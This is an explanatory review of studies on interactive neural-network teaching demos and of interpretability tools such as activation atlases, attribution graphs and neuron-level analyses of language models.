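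One question was arguably unfair to PatchLens users, because all its answers mentioned the model's weights, a word their tutorial never taught. Without that question, the gap in scores falls from 1.22 questions to 0.91. Including six people who had been excluded reduces the gap to 0.54, but Transformer Explainer users scored higher in every version of the analysis. The study had no pre-test and no untaught control group, so it can't show how much people learned from either tool.

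The groups behaved very differently, however. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Apart from the supplied examples, nearly everything the Transformer Explainer users ran was an extension of the tool's default sentence. Part of this difference comes from the tools' design, since PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with one already in place. But PatchLens users could have run only the 18 prompts in the tutorial, and most wrote some of their own.

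One tutorial prompt, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", shows that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. One participant changed the color to a kind of pet, and also asked for their mother's name, which they had "told" the model yesterday. These were small experiments, each testing a definite question. Asking more questions did not lead to higher scores on this test, but no test item required designing an experiment, which is the skill PatchLens users had practised.

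### Guidance

The tutorial also strongly influenced people's PatchLens prompts, which mostly kept the form of a question they had seen and changed its content. Lincroft and colleagues had intended the tutorial to guide people in this way. They cited a 1998 review by Ton de Jong and Wouter van Joolingen for the finding that unguided exploration of simulations reliably does worse than guided exploration.

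In a preliminary study with 145 people, 74% preferred Transformer Explainer to a blog post, but some complained that they didn't know what to look at first. Cho and colleagues then added a 20-page guide that highlights the relevant part of the screen and suggests things to try. In the later study, users rated this guide the most helpful feature, above entering their own text. The 73.3% quiz score therefore reflects use of the demo with the guide.

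This fits Victor's complaint about widgets that leave readers in a sandbox. But none of the three controlled studies compared the same demo with and without guidance, so we don't know how much guidance helps. More activity doesn't replace guidance, since Zhao and colleagues found mostly weak or non-significant correlations between how much people did in an explorable and how much they improved.

### Feeling that one understands

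In Cho and colleagues' study, video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer said the material was "not confusing, but hard to retain". *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), on physics teaching, cites earlier warnings that using explainer videos on their own carries a high risk of a false sense of understanding.

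Cho and colleagues suggest that interactive tools may protect against this, because users who try something get immediate feedback on what they do and don't understand. The other two studies offer little support for that idea. In Zhao and colleagues' language-model group, explorable users' ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, although their test scores had fallen. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but got fewer questions right (57% against 67%).

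Within each group in the PatchLens study, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But self-ratings are poor evidence of which of two tools taught more, and this limits what readers can conclude from Sharma and Rawassizadeh's usefulness rankings.

A demo can also make people feel they understand less. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students in a workshop. Some students became more confident that they could explain how language models produce text, while those who had been the most confident at the start became less so. Lincroft and colleagues think these students realized they had overestimated their knowledge. That is plausible, but the workshop included no test that could confirm it.

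### After the session

All three controlled studies tested people immediately after a single session, and none checked what they remembered a week or a month later. This is a serious gap, because the demos are meant to build lasting intuition. AI-generated visualizations helped novice programmers in the short run but not in later exams, and the benefits of neural network demos could easily fade in the same way.

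The studies also did not test whether people went on to use AI more sensibly. Lincroft and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other kinds of teaching. In one experiment, by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop students from accepting its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often.

None of these studies tested demos with working researchers. Smilkov and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by asking whether small "research playgrounds" could give researchers new insights as well as teach students. A multiple-choice quiz couldn't test this, because nobody yet knows the right answers to the questions a researcher would ask.

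## From demos to research instruments in interpretability

A student who notices something in TensorFlow Playground can ask a teacher whether it is right, but a researcher has nobody to ask. A research instrument therefore has to help researchers notice something unexpected and find out whether it is real. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare noticing the unexpected to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution. Finding out whether an observation is real requires experiments aimed at a particular hypothesis.

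### Reading LSTM cells

Other researchers had tried to interpret individual LSTM cells before the handwriting article appeared. For *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text according to the activation of one cell at a time. Many cells had no obvious meaning, but one was on only inside quotation marks, and another changed steadily along each line, which would help to predict the line break.

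To check that the LSTM used distant information, they compared it with a model limited to about 20 characters of context. The LSTM's advantage in predicting a closing brace was small when the opening brace was nearby and grew once the opening brace was outside the other model's context. So the network as a whole retains information about the opening brace, but the comparison doesn't show which cell stores it.

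LSTMVis, which Hendrik Strobelt, Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues released in 2016, lets a user search for a pattern of cell activity. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the program lists the cells that stay above it throughout the phrase. It then finds other passages in which the same cells are active together. If the phrase is "a little prince" and nearly all the matches are noun phrases, the user may guess that the cells respond to noun phrases, and can check this by colouring the matches by part of speech. This is safer than reading a heatmap of one handwriting sample, because a coincidence in one passage is unlikely to recur in hundreds, but it still shows only a correlation.

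Neither project shares an author with the handwriting article, whose Ian Johnson is a different person from Justin Johnson. The projects may resemble the article simply because all three address the same problem.

### Interfaces as maps of a model

The link to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* is firmer. Carter wrote it with Michael Nielsen a year after the handwriting article. The earlier article ended by recommending that people put models and graphics in the same environment. Carter and Nielsen (2017) went further, arguing that an interface to a model's internal representations can give people new ways to think. They described such interfaces as a kind of cartography.

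Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter in a 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, but the model generates it from only 40 numbers. The user drags some bold fonts into one box and some ordinary fonts into another, and the program computes

bolding vector = average of the bold fonts − average of the others

If each font were described by only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to a font at (0, 4) gives (1, 3.5), a somewhat bolder version.

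When the font tool makes an "A" bolder, it lowers the bar to keep the hole open, whereas a crude program would thicken the strokes until the hole filled up. Carter and Nielsen compared this with the bold versions of professional fonts and found that designers do the same, so the model had learned a real design rule.

However, the name a user gives a direction can be misleading. The essay cites Tom White's observation that in some models, adding a "smile" vector to a face also makes it look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photos were smiling.

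The essay did not persuade everyone who cared about interactive media. In an email headed *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence*, Victor (2017) told the two authors that the notes on their draft might read as oppositional because "I'm opposed".

### Activation atlases

Carter, Johnson and Olah went on to study image classifiers using feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which announced their *Distill* article of the same name, acknowledged that earlier pictures of neurons did not show how the neurons affect what the network does. The new article combined the pictures with estimates of how much each activation supports each possible answer. A reader could point at part of a photo and see what the network detected there and which answers that detection supported.

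This works for one photo at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built a map from a million. Johnson inspired the original idea, Olah contributed to the methods and text, and the article cites Carter and Nielsen's essay, so its descent from the earlier work is well documented. The network is InceptionV1, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2014. To make an atlas, a program does the following:

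1. It runs a million training images through the network and records the activations at one random position in each, which gives a million lists of several hundred numbers.
2. It uses UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place similar lists near each other on a flat map.
3. It draws a grid over the map and averages the lists in each square.
4. For each average, it generates an image that would produce similar activations.

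Step 4 needs a score for how well a candidate image matches. If v is the average and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the score is

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is larger for stronger activations. The second, the cosine, is 1 when h and v have exactly the same proportions and smaller when they don't. With n = 1, an image with a first factor of 10 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 5, while one with 8 and 0.9 scores 7.2, so the weaker match ranks higher because its proportions are closer.

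Each square also shows the name of the class it most supports. The program estimates a square's support for a class by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class's score changes as that activation increases, then adding the results. For example, if the activations are 2 and 1 and their rates for "fireboat" are 0.5 and −0.2, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

The reader can zoom in, change layers, or pick a class and fade out everything that doesn't support it. Picking "fireboat" in a middle layer highlights windows, cranes and water. Another view compares two classes by arranging the images from left to right by which class they favour.

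When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. They guessed that one detector was responding both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

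They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, using patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the animal. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two in five images, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. A patch of noodles, meant to turn a frying pan into a wok, worked less well in the example they examined. The display would lead one to expect this weaker effect, because the noodle images were nearer the middle of the comparison.

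A success rate of two in five is good for ideas that people got from looking at pictures, though computer-optimised patches work far more reliably. The test confirms that a baseball pushes the network towards "shark", but not that a shared detector is the reason. Researchers could test that directly by suppressing the detector and checking whether the baseball still worked. Carter and colleagues also warn that some comparisons suggest no patch, that some images have no effect, and that they tested only one network.

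The layout of an atlas depends on the settings, as with the handwriting heatmap. It is also hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks, so the authors thought atlases were inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

### Attribution graphs

Carter and Olah also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which traces how a language model arrives at its next token. Unlike the atlas, which shows what a network can represent, the paper's graphs show steps in a computation.

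After the attention step, a block of neurons in each layer of the model processes each token separately. These neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the blocks. It was made of units called "features", which were trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs as closely as possible with only a few active at once. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

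A researcher picks a prompt and an output token to explain. Each node in the resulting graph is an active feature, an input token, a possible output, or an error, meaning the part of a block's output that the features failed to reproduce. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge that starts at a feature,

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. If one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, its edge is 1.2. If another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.3, its edge is −0.6, and the total input is 0.6. The edges can be added this way because the method holds the model's attention fixed.

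Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the program prunes it. It first turns the sizes of each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies the shares along each path. If a word supplies half of a feature's input, and that feature supplies 40% of the input to the output node, the path has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, and the program drops the nodes with the least influence. In one example, a loose setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means the graph accounts for everything. The default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70.

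The researcher then clicks through the nodes, reads texts that activate each feature, and groups similar features by hand. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D mattered here, so they went into one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, so the final diagram partly reflects the researcher's judgement.

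Researchers test a diagram by reversing the sign of a group's activations in the original model and checking whether the later groups and the output change as the edges predict. For 36 + 59, the graph had one set of paths for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths, and the 8 could come from adding 9 to itself. If so, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91, which also supports separate paths but does not fit the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

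Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predicted influence correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. The case studies also used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

The method can't answer some questions because it doesn't explain attention. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended with "(B) 1945". The graph traced this answer to features on the tokens just after "(B)", but couldn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

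### Neuronpedia and the tools of 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools for open models, with an interactive explorer on the website Neuronpedia. The underlying library, *circuit-tracer*, uses the same browser interface as the original research, so the demo and the research instrument are the same software. The library also lets users set features to any value. Anthropic posted graphs that its researchers hadn't analysed yet and invited the public to look for circuits in them.

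People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' report. That count measures use, not discoveries, but the report also describes some findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the small model Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then features for answering "Austin". It also had shortcuts that went directly from Dallas to Austin.

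Lindsey and colleagues warn that each attribution graph traces one prompt and doesn't reveal a general algorithm. The findings also depend on the choice of units. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables, perhaps because the features aren't trained to preserve the helix.

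A newer tool, the J-lens, improves on the logit lens that PatchLens uses. It comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and is meant to pick out concepts that the model is poised to put into words. In simplified form:

scores = W × J × h

As before, h is a token's state at some layer and W converts states into scores for tokens. The new part, J, describes how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over many texts. If later layers usually swapped two numbers in h, the logit lens would give misleading scores because it doesn't account for the swap, as the J-lens does.

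Some positions in those texts add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. It groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Anyone can try it on Neuronpedia.

### Why a good display can mislead

The main objection to all these tools is that an attractive display makes people too confident in what they see. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by observing 11 data scientists and surveying 197. The tools in the study were charts of how much each input affected a model's predictions. Many of these professionals trusted the charts too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, so expertise alone does little to prevent the problem.

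*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed how a careful researcher can go wrong too. A common way to label a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a theme. The team did this for neurons in BERT, an early language model, using several collections of text, and found that a neuron could have a clear theme in one collection and a different, equally clear theme in another. The themes were real, but they partly reflected which collection the team had used.

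Adam Pearce, who co-wrote that paper, later became a core contributor to *Circuit Tracing*. Its displays include texts that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, which makes this mistake easier to catch. Labels based on example texts can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to be for any sum ending in 5, but when they plotted each addition feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they discovered that it was for "6 + 9". No such complete plot exists for a feature that seems to be about, say, harmful requests.

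AI now makes it easy to produce a polished display of an unchecked result, so readers can't judge an experiment by how professional its charts look. Elie's *J-space, open models* presents six experiments on the J-lens, and every chart is interactive. An AI model helped devise the experiments, ran them almost by itself and wrote most of the article. Elie says so at the top and warns that the design may not make sense to an expert.

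### Can people read single neurons?

A dispute in late 2026 concerns this problem. Researchers had moved from neurons to learned features partly because some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Carter, Nick Cammarata and others, illustrated superposition with a circuit from InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread into several dog neurons.

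*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a misreading. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car among the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only one of its kind in the original paper, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. If Cammarata is right, the diagram helped mislead much of the field for six years.

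Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America (2026).

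In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported tests by intervention in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description like "Colorado" rules out most random text. In a harder test, the model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

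The first result looks less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, rather than 7.8%. That was a smaller share than the smallest Gemma 3 needed, but about twenty times as many neurons, all of which a person has to read to follow the computation.

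*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic supported, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the Gospels (John the evangelist). The two questions seem an arbitrary mixture without this link, which an automatic description of what activates the neuron did not include.

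They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This agrees with Cammarata's view but measures something different, because it would not count a neuron that did two unrelated jobs on separate occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so reading one neuron rarely explains an answer.

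The choice of text remains a weak point, as it was for BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this criticism of the Goodfire work by Cammarata and Tigges, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how models behave in situations nobody has sampled. None of these studies examined an LSTM, so they can't establish whether cell 494 in the handwriting network predicts pen lifts.

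A more demanding test is whether the readings are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to steer models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models, though they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
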